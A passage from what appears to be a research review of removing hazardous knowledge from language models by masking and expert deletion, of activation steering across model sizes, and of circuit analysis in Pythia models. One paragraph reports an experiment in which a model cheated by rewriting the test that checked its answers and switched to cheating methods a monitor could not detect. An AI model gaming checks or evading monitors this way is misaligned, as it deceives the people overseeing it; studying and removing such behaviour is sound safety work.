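| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, after deletion | 1% | 62% | 95% |
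| Weak filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It lost about 5% of the compute spent on general knowledge (the paper also gives 6%). The filtered models exceed 100% because they were trained with the same compute on fewer subjects.

Before deletion, the full version of this model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model with 15% of the compute, so it would be of little use to a vetted biologist. The team then designated more neurons and let biology text also change the token embeddings and some shared MLP weights. This raised the figure to 70% for the full version, but left it at 12% after deletion. A developer therefore has to choose between a more capable full version and a more thorough deletion.

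### How much retraining brings the knowledge back

To test whether the knowledge of biology was gone, Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on equal parts biology and other text until its loss on biology text matched that of an ordinary model. The unlearning method they used, RMU, retrains a finished model so that its activations on unwanted text move towards a random direction. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology to recover, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models 92 million each.

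The masked model started with slightly worse general knowledge, which might have slowed its relearning. The team therefore repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped training early, when their general loss matched the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the method removed some of the biology only superficially.

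Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could also get around a deletion without retraining the model, by supplying the missing facts in the prompt, as others have found with filtered models. A reader of Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong asked whether deletion will remain useful once models can learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. The retraining tests do not cover this case, because they measure how quickly a model learns from text that someone gives it.

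### Leakage at different sizes

Leakage is the share of the missed text that effectively reaches the weights that remain after deletion. Shilov and colleagues define it as

leakage = *T*_equivalent / *T*_missed

where *T*_missed is the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked run, and *T*_equivalent is the number that would teach an ordinary model the same amount of Spanish. In one run, the classifier missed 144 million tokens, and the model ended up with as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000. Leakage was therefore about 0.007. For a filter it is always 1, because every missed token trains the model normally.

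Leakage fell consistently as model size increased from 8 to 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 for miss rates up to 40%. If the trend continued, masking would suit frontier systems better than the small models it has been tested on.

But these four models span only an eightfold range in size, and Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, is about 550 times as large as the largest of them. The team also trained larger models on more text and kept the number of designated neurons the same, so the designated share of each MLP block fell from 12.5% to about 3%. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. The total amount leaked can also grow while the leakage rate falls. If the rate halves and the amount of missed text grows eightfold, four times as much gets through.

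### Larger models in 2026

The closest follow-up is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). Its method, GRAM, adds several small modules to each MLP block, one for each sensitive subject. A virology text always trains the virology module, but it trains the rest of the model in only some batches, about half in the main experiment. The operator can then switch each module on or off, so one model can serve users with different permissions.

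In that experiment, models of 800 million parameters learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as separable subjects. With complete labels, GRAM came close to separately filtered models on both kept and deleted subjects. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, GRAM performed on the deleted subjects like an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute, compared with 85% for filtering. GRAM's advantage with missing labels was thus replicated in a model about three times the size of the Wikipedia one. But at 60%, GRAM was still far from fully removing the subjects, partly because training on general text also makes technical text easier to predict.

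They also compared GRAM with filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further both methods left it behind an ordinary model on the deleted subjects, and GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general language from any text, while larger ones also learn specialist knowledge, which they cannot pick up from other subjects.

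This hundredfold range is the best evidence on how the approach performs across model sizes, but it does not test whether the leakage trend replicates, because the size series used complete labels. The test with missing labels used only the 800-million-parameter model. With complete labels, a simpler method, which trains a model without the sensitive subjects and then adds a small adapter for each, also gave results close to filtering at every size. The two largest sizes had one run each, and GRAM's score for retained virology at 5 billion parameters did not fit the pattern of the other results, which the team attributes to its training settings. The team has not tested whether the separation survives instruction tuning.

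Most developers already have a trained model and would prefer not to retrain it from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into separate experts after pretraining, using three mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3.5-35B. In each layer, they copied eight experts that were activated more by hazardous text than by general text. They then trained the copies only on hazardous text and the originals only on general text, while the router learned to send each kind of text to its own experts. Finally, they deleted the copies and used a light round of RMU to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

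The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. "Later" means after further training on 250 million tokens of general instructions that excluded life-science subjects.

| Model | Original | Moved and deleted | Later | RMU alone | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
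| Gemma-4-26B | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

Jin and colleagues did the later training with the removable experts attached and cut them out afterwards. The results in the table look strong, but they cover only the case where the developer continues training. An outsider who downloads the reduced model would retrain it without those experts to absorb hazardous knowledge, and the table does not measure how well the model would resist that.

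Deletion also caused less of the fall in accuracy than the table might suggest. In Intern-S2, cutting out the experts lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, and most of the remaining fall came with the RMU clean-up. The cut did remove something specific, because deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left accuracy at 78.9%. For Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues report a loss of less than 3 points on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, but this is relative to the version that still has the added experts. Compared with the original model, the reduced model lost 5.2 points, from 82.4 to 77.2. Biology and health questions account for much of the MMLU loss across the three models.

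Ward and colleagues used masking to remove a behaviour instead of a subject. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. A monitor could detect only one way of cheating. When they penalised the cheating it detected, the model switched to another way of cheating on about 26% of attempts. In the masked version, flagged attempts changed only a set of added neurons, and the model hardly cheated once the team had deleted those neurons. The share of puzzles it solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

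This is a form of debugging, since a developer who notices some instances of a fault can remove others without tracing its cause. But it is weak evidence of absorption, because the model was already getting its reward from the detectable trick, so training did little to push it toward the others.

That explanation does not apply to a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, because the model learned from fixed recordings of coding sessions. Half of the recordings involved cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating ones were labeled. After deletion, the model never cheated on 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. A model trained on perfectly filtered recordings cheated on about 30% of them. But each method had only one training run. Also, a model that does not follow an explicit instruction is not clearly easier to control.

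Alex Cloud co-authored this paper and the gradient routing, selective masking and GRAM papers, so the Jin team's work is the most independent test of the general approach.

### Decodable and detachable

Special training would be unnecessary if ordinary models already kept each subject in its own neurons. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for removable groups of neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B in *Decodable but Not Detachable*. They compared four broad subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and, separately, English, Spanish, Chinese and code.

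For each neuron, they measured the average size of its activation on each of the four kinds of text, then divided each average by the sum of all four to get the neuron's share for that kind. An unspecialised neuron has a share of 0.25 for each. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 0.60 in the comparison of languages and code, but none of the 939,008 neurons did in the comparison of subjects.

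They then switched off the 2% of neurons most specific to each kind of text, and subtracted the damage done by switching off the same number of random neurons. For languages and code, nearly all the damage was to the target. In Mistral-7B, switching off the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 and on English by only 0.013. For subjects, the average damage to the target was at most 2.4 times the damage to the others. The neuron sets for different subjects hardly overlapped, so switching off one subject's neurons can still damage other subjects even when the sets are separate. The same may be true of the subject-specific neurons that Zhou and colleagues found scattered across experts.

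Yet a simple classifier reading the activations could identify the subject more than 85% of the time. Suppose biology questions give two neurons activations of 1.1 and 0.9, and physics questions give them 0.9 and 1.1. Checking which neuron is more active identifies the subject every time, but both subjects use both neurons, so deleting either one damages both. A consistent difference in activations is enough to identify the subject, but a capability can be removed without damaging others only if it depends on parts they don't need.

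Even the language and code neurons could not be deleted without some damage to other abilities. On a test of 150 school-level maths problems, the models scored 16 to 24 percentage points lower after losing their code neurons than after random deletion.

Armstrong and colleagues also report that these groups become more important as models get larger, because the average damage to the target rose from 1.82 to 2.19 to 3.37 across the three models. But the models come from different families and were trained on different data. Chinese also accounts for most of the damage in Mistral-7B, where the average for English, Spanish and code is only about 1.6. The increase may therefore be due more to how Mistral learned Chinese than to its size.

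They think separate neurons form when training texts already differ in their tokens, as Spanish and English do but biology and physics mostly do not. If so, masking could still create a separation that ordinary training lacks, but the falling leakage is less reassuring, because Shilov and colleagues measured it across model sizes only for Spanish and English, which ordinary models tend to separate anyway. They tested masking on biology at only one size.

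## Activation steering tested on models from 160 million to 72 billion parameters

Sparse weights, built-in concepts, expert pools and gradient masks all have to be introduced during training. Activation steering works on a finished model because it changes the activations, not the weights. It takes so little computation that researchers have tried it on models from 160 million to 72 billion parameters, a far wider range than for most of the training-time methods. They disagree about whether steering gets easier or harder as models grow, and much of the disagreement comes from teams measuring different things.

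### Making and adding a steering vector

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024. An investigator runs the model on examples that show a trait and on matched examples that don't, and records the residual stream at one layer. The steering vector is

*v* = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

While the model generates text, software changes the activation *h* at that layer to

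*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *v*

where *α* is the strength. A negative strength suppresses the trait. The investigator then compares the steered and unsteered models on new prompts.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the trait is enthusiasm. Two enthusiastic reviews give activations of (4, 3) and (2, 5), with a mean of (3, 4). Two flat reviews give (1, 2) and (1, 4), with a mean of (1, 3). The steering vector is therefore (2, 1). A new prompt, "The concert was", has the activation (1, 3). Suppose also that the model scores three possible next words from an activation (*x*, *y*). "Fine" scores *y*, "wonderful" scores 2*x*, and "confetti", which makes no sense here, scores 3*x* − 6. Turning the scores into probabilities gives:

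| Strength | Activation | "fine" | "wonderful" | "confetti" | Score of "wonderful" minus "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | 73% | 27% | 0.2% | −1 |
| 1 | (3, 4) | 11% | 84% | 4% | 2 |
| 2 | (5, 5) | 0.5% | 73% | 27% | 5 |
| 3 | (7, 6) | under 0.1% | 27% | 73% | 8 |

Steering works well at a strength of 1. Above 2.5, "confetti" becomes the most likely word because the vector raises its score faster than any other word's. The gap between the scores of "wonderful" and "fine" keeps growing, so a strength of 3 would get the best result on a test that compares only those two words, even though the model mostly writes nonsense at that strength.

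Real models follow a similar curve. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to flattering the user. As steering increased, most traits peaked at a low or moderate steering strength and then faded, while the text became steadily less coherent.

### The Pythia series

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison across model sizes. Billa steered five Pythia models with 23 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold. Every prompt had a one-word answer, and Billa measured the effect as the change in the target word's probability at the best layer.

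Billa also used the logit lens to measure how accessible each concept was. A model normally applies its output step only to the last layer's activations, and the logit lens applies it to an earlier layer's. Accessibility is the share of prompts for which the right word then ranks first, measured at the layer where that share is highest.

| Pythia model | Mean accessibility | Concepts above 0.1 | Mean change in probability |
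|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.055 | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 0.075 | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 0.087 | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 0.111 | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 0.118 | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

Billa calls a concept steerable if its accessibility, a predictor of steering, is above 0.1. The number of steerable concepts rises from 5 to 9 and levels off after 2.8 billion parameters, but this counts the concepts predicted to respond to steering, not those that did. Accessibility also predicts steering least well in the smallest model, where the count is lowest. Its rank correlation with the observed effect was 0.42 there and 0.86 in the two largest models.

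The observed effect grew about 3.4-fold from the smallest model to the largest. But it was already slightly bigger in the 410-million-parameter model than in the largest one, so there is no clear upward trend without the smallest model. These figures are better evidence that the smallest model responds poorly to steering than that steering keeps improving with size.

Concepts may also be more accessible in larger models because those models know more answers. In Gemma-2-2B, accessibility on five broader types of task was between 0.47 and 0.95 for prompts the model answered correctly, and no higher than 0.17 for those it got wrong. If a model doesn't know which continent a country is in, a vector for "Asia" has little relevant knowledge to act on.

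### Seventeen models with matched strengths

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, argue that strengths like *α* are not comparable between models. In the concert example, the vector is 2.24 long and the activation 3.16, so a strength of 1 is a push 71% as large as the activation. If another model had activations ten times as long, the same vector would be a push of only 7%. In the Qwen3 models that Wu and colleagues tested, the raw vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activation, with no clear relation to size. They therefore set the strength as a fraction *c* of the activation's length:

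*h*′ = *h* + *c* × |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

The researchers made steering vectors for 24 concepts and measured how much each one raised the log probability of related words relative to that of a matched control, such as Tokyo for Paris. A concept passed only if the control's vector reversed the effect and random vectors did not produce it. They used some of the concepts to choose the layer and steering strength, then scored the others.

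| Qwen3 model | Share passing, one fixed layer and strength | Share passing, chosen layer and strength | Mean effect, chosen layer and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The effect seemed to increase steadily with model size under a cruder procedure that used raw steering strengths, kept the layer and strength fixed, and measured the probability of a single first token. Correcting any one of these three choices removed the trend. With all three corrected, the best estimate is that the effect rises by 0.31 with each doubling in model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73).

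Even a slope at the top of that interval would add only about 3.3 to the effect between the smallest and largest models, while the effect fell by more than 10 between the 1.7B and 4B models alone. Any effect of size seems smaller than the effect of whatever else differs between the Qwen3 models. Wu and colleagues claim only that they detected no trend. Each Qwen3 model had its own training run, and the researchers estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

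They also steered five models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The mean effects ranged from 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B, and every confidence interval was above zero, so steering still works at 72 billion parameters. The effect fell from 13.1 in Qwen3-14B to 4.9 in Qwen3-32B, but this may not be due to size, because the team tried fewer layers and strengths on the large models and could have missed better settings. Effects also varied widely between model families. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had the biggest effect of all 17 models at 29.4, more than four times that of Qwen3-4B.

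Wu and colleagues cite one systematic study of steering across model sizes, in which Ali and colleagues (2025) found that steering grew weaker in larger Llama 2 models. Wu and colleagues point out that using raw steering strengths can make steering falsely appear to weaken with model size as easily as to strengthen.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, split models of 4 to 70 billion parameters across four graphics cards and steered them without extra passes through the model. Stronger steering moved the answers further, with an average slope of 0.702. Because this slope is averaged over models, it doesn't show whether the effect changes with model size. The paper also looks unfinished, since one table's caption still includes a reminder to replace dummy values.

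### Steering towards English

Smaller models had the advantage on a different task. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, asked Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion the same multiple-choice questions in many languages. For Swahili, for example, the steering vector was the mean activation on the English questions minus the mean on the Swahili ones. Adding it when a model read a Swahili question made its answers more like those it gave in English, and the smaller models became more accurate. Steering in the opposite direction made the answers diverge and lowered accuracy.

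Logit lens results suggest a reason. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the activations were closer to the English answers than to those in the language of the question. In the larger models, they moved towards the language of the question. Lim and colleagues found that this separation between languages tended to go with lower accuracy and less shared knowledge, but did less harm in larger models, perhaps because they have room to store and retrieve facts in each language.

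### Why the trends differ

Part of the conflict arises because Billa measured changes in probability, while Wu and colleagues measured changes in log probability. Suppose steering raises the probability of a word from 0.1% to 1% in one model and from 30% to 60% in another. The second model looks far easier to steer in terms of probability (a change of 0.30 versus 0.009), but the first looks easier in terms of log probability (2.3 versus 0.7). If larger models already give the right kind of word a higher probability before steering, the same increase in log probability can look like growing control in Billa's figures and like no trend in Wu and colleagues'.

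The tasks also measure different things. Billa's prompts require the model to know the answer, which favours larger models. In Wu and colleagues' test, the vector only has to make talk of Paris more likely in a neutral sentence. Lim and colleagues' vector has to make the model answer correctly more often. A large model could shift towards English just as readily without becoming more accurate, because it can already retrieve the fact in Swahili.

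Differences in experimental controls and model families explain more of the difference in results. Billa added the raw steering vector, but used Pythia models, which were trained on the same data with the same recipe. Wu and colleagues matched steering strengths and tested control directions, but their models did not share one recipe. No study applied these controls to models trained on the same data with the same recipe. For simple concepts, the evidence so far supports the modest claim that steering still works in models of up to 72 billion parameters, with no reliable gain or loss from size.

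### Predicting which traits will respond

Steering is unreliable even within one model. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested it on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of two-choice questions about attitudes and behaviour. On average, steering shifted answers in the intended direction, but about a third of individual answers moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Operators would therefore benefit from knowing in advance whether a steering vector will work.

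Evidence is mixed on whether steering works better when examples with and without the trait have very different activations. Bas and Novak found essentially no correlation (−0.045) between this separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours. But Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found correlations of 0.69 to 0.82 in six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety.

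These results are compatible, because "separation" meant different things. Bhattarai and Alhanai divided it by the spread of the examples:

signal-to-noise = |*v*|² / (*S*₊ + *S*₋)

*S*₊ is the average squared distance between the examples with the trait and their mean, and *S*₋ is the same for the examples without it. For the enthusiastic and flat reviews, the ratio is 5 / (2 + 1), or about 1.67. If the reviews were scattered twice as far around the same two means, the steering vector would not change, but the ratio would fall to 5 / 12, or about 0.42, and the operator would have good reason to trust the vector less.

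Bas and Novak did not adjust for spread. They also describe their measure in two ways, as a difference between activations and as a difference between trait scores, so it is unclear which of these failed to predict success.

The two papers also defined success differently. Bas and Novak asked another language model to rate free text for the trait and used the average rating without subtracting the unsteered model's rating, so a trait the model already shows would score well even with a useless vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how fast the gap between the scores of two answer options grew with steering strength. As in the last column of the concert example, that gap can keep growing after the text has broken down. Their ratio may therefore predict how far an answer moves but not whether the result is usable.

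Other measures support the idea that consistency matters more than raw distance. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences within pairs of examples pointed the same way, and when the two groups of examples overlapped less along the steering direction. Billa's accessibility measure had a rank correlation with the steering effect of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Part of that correlation comes from concepts with no accessibility, which steering hardly ever moves. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but at least 0.84 in two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B.

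Being able to detect a concept in a model's activations does not guarantee that steering will work. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained classifier could identify the answer group with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering the early layers had no effect. Armstrong and colleagues found the same gap between detection and control when they deleted neurons for subjects that a classifier could easily recognise.

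Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a trait. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction, but was only weakly related to how many other features were active. A low ratio might therefore mean that the examples are poor or too few, rather than that the model lacks the trait. This fits Bas and Novak's results, in which steering improved as they added examples, even though the raw separation shrank.

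The ratio predicted steering about equally well in small and larger models:

| Family | Smaller model | Correlation | Larger model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 4B | 0.81 | 14B | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.81 | 12B | 0.82 |
| Llama | 3B | 0.75 | 8B | 0.69 |

Prediction therefore looks feasible for two-choice questions, but whether it works for free text is still an open question. The obvious experiment would compare this ratio with the *improvement* in judged trait scores, at steering strengths that leave the writing fluent.

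### The cost to other abilities

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set a limit on the drop in test scores before choosing how strongly to steer. The study covered seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 combinations. For each one, Raj picked the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the drop on three multiple-choice tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. Raj then measured the behaviour change and the score drop again on new questions, using the same settings.

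| Allowed loss | Combinations with a nonzero setting | Still within the limit and effective on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The first row is worse than its percentage suggests, because for 32 of the 56 combinations the best permitted setting was no steering. Only 9 of the 56, or 16%, ended up with a setting that held up in testing. Of the other 24 combinations' settings, 23 still changed the behaviour as intended, so that was rarely why a setting failed. Raj adds that some failures may come from the uncertainty of a test with few questions, which makes a 1-point limit hard to satisfy even if steering does no harm.

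The effects depended on the learned direction. The steering vectors raised the average probability of the intended answer by 0.124, while random vectors of the same length raised it by about 0.001.

Settings that passed the three tests still worsened performance on other measures. With the settings chosen for a 3-point limit, accuracy on school-level maths problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. That test had 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.6%.

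Moving from two-choice questions to free text exposed another weakness. Raj had a language model rate written answers from 0 to 4 for three of the behaviours:

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only flattery could be steered both up and down. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it. In a few cases, Llama 3.1 did not finish its answer even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The multiple-choice results would have led an operator to expect control over all three behaviors.

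Bas and Novak found larger losses in free text. Averaged over all their trials, steered answers scored 49.3 out of 100 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while answers obtained by prompting scored about 88 and 80.

### Broad traits and exact wording

Prompting is the obvious alternative to a steering vector, and it has a clear advantage when the request is specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark with requests at three levels of detail. For example, the first level might require the model to express autonomy, the second to do so by presenting decisions as self-made, and the third to include the term "self-authored".

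The team tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target, for following the original instruction and for fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three scores for personality traits in Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Broad trait | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
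| Mean-difference vector | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Vector trained on preferred answers | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

At the first two levels, vectors work as well as a prompt or better. For exact wording, the ordinary mean-difference vector works no better than no steering, and the same was true in the other two models and for targets involving sentiment and style. Training the vector helps a lot, much as Steerling's built-in directions became more effective after the model was trained with them, but a trained vector is still much less effective than a prompt.

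A plausible explanation is that a steering vector applies the same push to every token, whereas "use this term once" requires a push at one point and none afterwards. The clinic's summariser needs this kind of precision, which a constant push towards negation would not provide.

Bas and Novak found a related limit in imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, where steering scored 51.4 out of 100 and prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.1. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. They suggest that a steering vector can strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply the facts that an imitation needs. All these comparisons used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't show whether steering catches up with prompting or falls further behind in larger models.

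### Carrying results from small models to larger ones

The choice of concepts carries over most easily. Billa found that a concept's accessibility in Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted how strongly it would steer Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. An investigator could therefore use a small model to discard unpromising concepts before spending time on a larger one. As before, part of the correlation comes from easy cases, the concepts that move in neither model.

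The right layer to steer is harder to guess. Raj steered behaviours best at layers 35% to 52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. The layer selected by Wu and colleagues' procedure for steering concepts was about 80% of the way through every Qwen3 model up to 14 billion parameters. When Billa tried to make two small models answer "Paris" where "London" was correct, steering the middle layer did nothing, but steering a later layer worked. A word may only need to reach the output, whereas a tendency such as refusal may have to be added earlier so that later layers can turn it into text. If so, a layer that works for one kind of target may not work for another, even in the same model.

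Copying the vector itself is harder still. A vector from Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers and the activations of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096, so one can't be added to the other. Mistral 7B's activations also have 4,096 numbers, but it and Llama were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect the hundredth number to mean the same thing in both. Raj therefore made new vectors for every model. To move a vector, an investigator would first have to learn a map between the two models, for instance by running both on the same text, and any error in the map would distort the vector.

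A fair test would compare the transferred vector with a random vector of the same length and with one made directly in the larger model. The second comparison is demanding because steering vectors are easy to make. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 examples were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, so running a few hundred examples through the larger model is enough to get a stable direction.

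## One mechanism traced in small and large models

Researchers usually make new steering vectors for each model, but explanations might carry over better. Someone who knows how a small ordinary model does a task may already understand much of how a larger one does it. Three things could carry over: the algorithm, which is the series of steps from input to answer; the kind of component that performs a step, such as an attention head that copies names; and the component's exact location, such as head 6 in layer 4.

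Knowing the algorithm lets an investigator predict where the larger model will fail. For example, OpenAI's sparse bracket counter revealed an error that dense models shared. Knowing the kind of component tells the investigator what to look for, but only knowing its location would let her go straight to the part that needs repair.

### Finding the indirect object

The best-studied example is a small grammatical task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers first mapped a circuit for this in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, then looked for it in the Pythia models. The circuit has three steps:

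| Step | Attention heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| 2 | S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) | Steer the name-mover heads away from "John" |
| 3 | Name-mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end |
| 3 | Copy-suppression heads | Lower the score of the repeated name |

A made-up example shows why the second step matters. If a name-mover head's query matches all three name mentions in the sentence with a strength of 2, and we ignore the other words, each mention gets a third of the attention. "John" appears twice, so the head copies it twice as strongly as "Mary". If the S-inhibition heads lower the match for both mentions of "John" to −1, "Mary" gets e² / (e² + 2e⁻¹), or about 91%, of the attention.

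To check a step, the team ran an altered sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that "John" becomes the right answer. They copied activations from that run into the original one along a single connection and measured how much the model's preference changed. A step's score is the effect of the heads with the expected role divided by the effect of all the heads that could have contributed at that step. A score of 100% would mean the heads with the expected role account for the whole effect.

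### What stayed the same in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues traced circuits for four tasks in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, they measured only performance. The tasks were identifying the indirect object, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, and they repeated the search at many points in training.

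The algorithm for identifying the indirect object carried over well. Every tested model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used broadly the same three steps. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. Once the circuit had formed, they stayed steady for the rest of training.

The kinds of component also carried over from small to large models, and they appeared at about the same point in training. Whatever the model's size, induction heads mostly formed soon after it had been trained on 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads after 2 to 8 billion. However, the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads, as the larger ones did. Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models, whereas in the original GPT-2 circuit they had lowered the score of the correct name.

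The number of heads and their locations changed much more. Larger models had larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues found that the extra heads took on the same roles rather than more specialised ones. Roles also moved between heads during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model kept its ability.

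If several heads share a role and can stand in for one another, debugging only one of them may change nothing that a user would notice. Suppose an investigator finds that two heads in a small model carry the "no" in "no history of diabetes". In a larger model, she should look for the same kind of head, expect to find more of them in different places, and test them as a group.

The evidence for a shared algorithm is good, but the test was lenient in places. In the first step, a head could qualify with an above-average score for induction or duplicate detection, although the team also checked such heads by hand. A score of 50% means that heads with no identified role account for half of a step's effect. The models all come from one family, and the tasks had to be easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues think it quite possible that trends would differ on harder tasks, which a model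 could solve in more ways.

### Locations differ even at the same size

Model size may not be the reason that heads appear in different places. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine training runs with different random starting points at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott studied a very simple kind of head, which attends to the token just before the current one, and scored each head by the average share of attention it gave that token.

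These heads emerged at about the same point in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score across all the models. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The heads' position was much less regular than their timing, and in the smallest models they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

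A head's exact location in one model is therefore a poor guide to its location in another, even when the models differ only by chance. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary in any case. Relative depth may be more useful, since the heads were somewhat more common in earlier and middle layers. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether the models' predictions depend on them.

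Trott also proposes more careful criteria for saying that two models have "the same" circuit. Two circuits can match in function, position, when they develop, how their parts connect, or where they lie in the space of possible weights. The Pythia circuits for the indirect object match in function, development and connections, but not in exact position. Trott treats a match in function as the minimum requirement and the other matches as extra evidence that the mechanism is the same.

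### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

In an earlier project, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, at a time when most circuit research used models hundreds of times smaller. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to decide which answer is right and then give its letter. They studied only how Chinchilla gives the letter.

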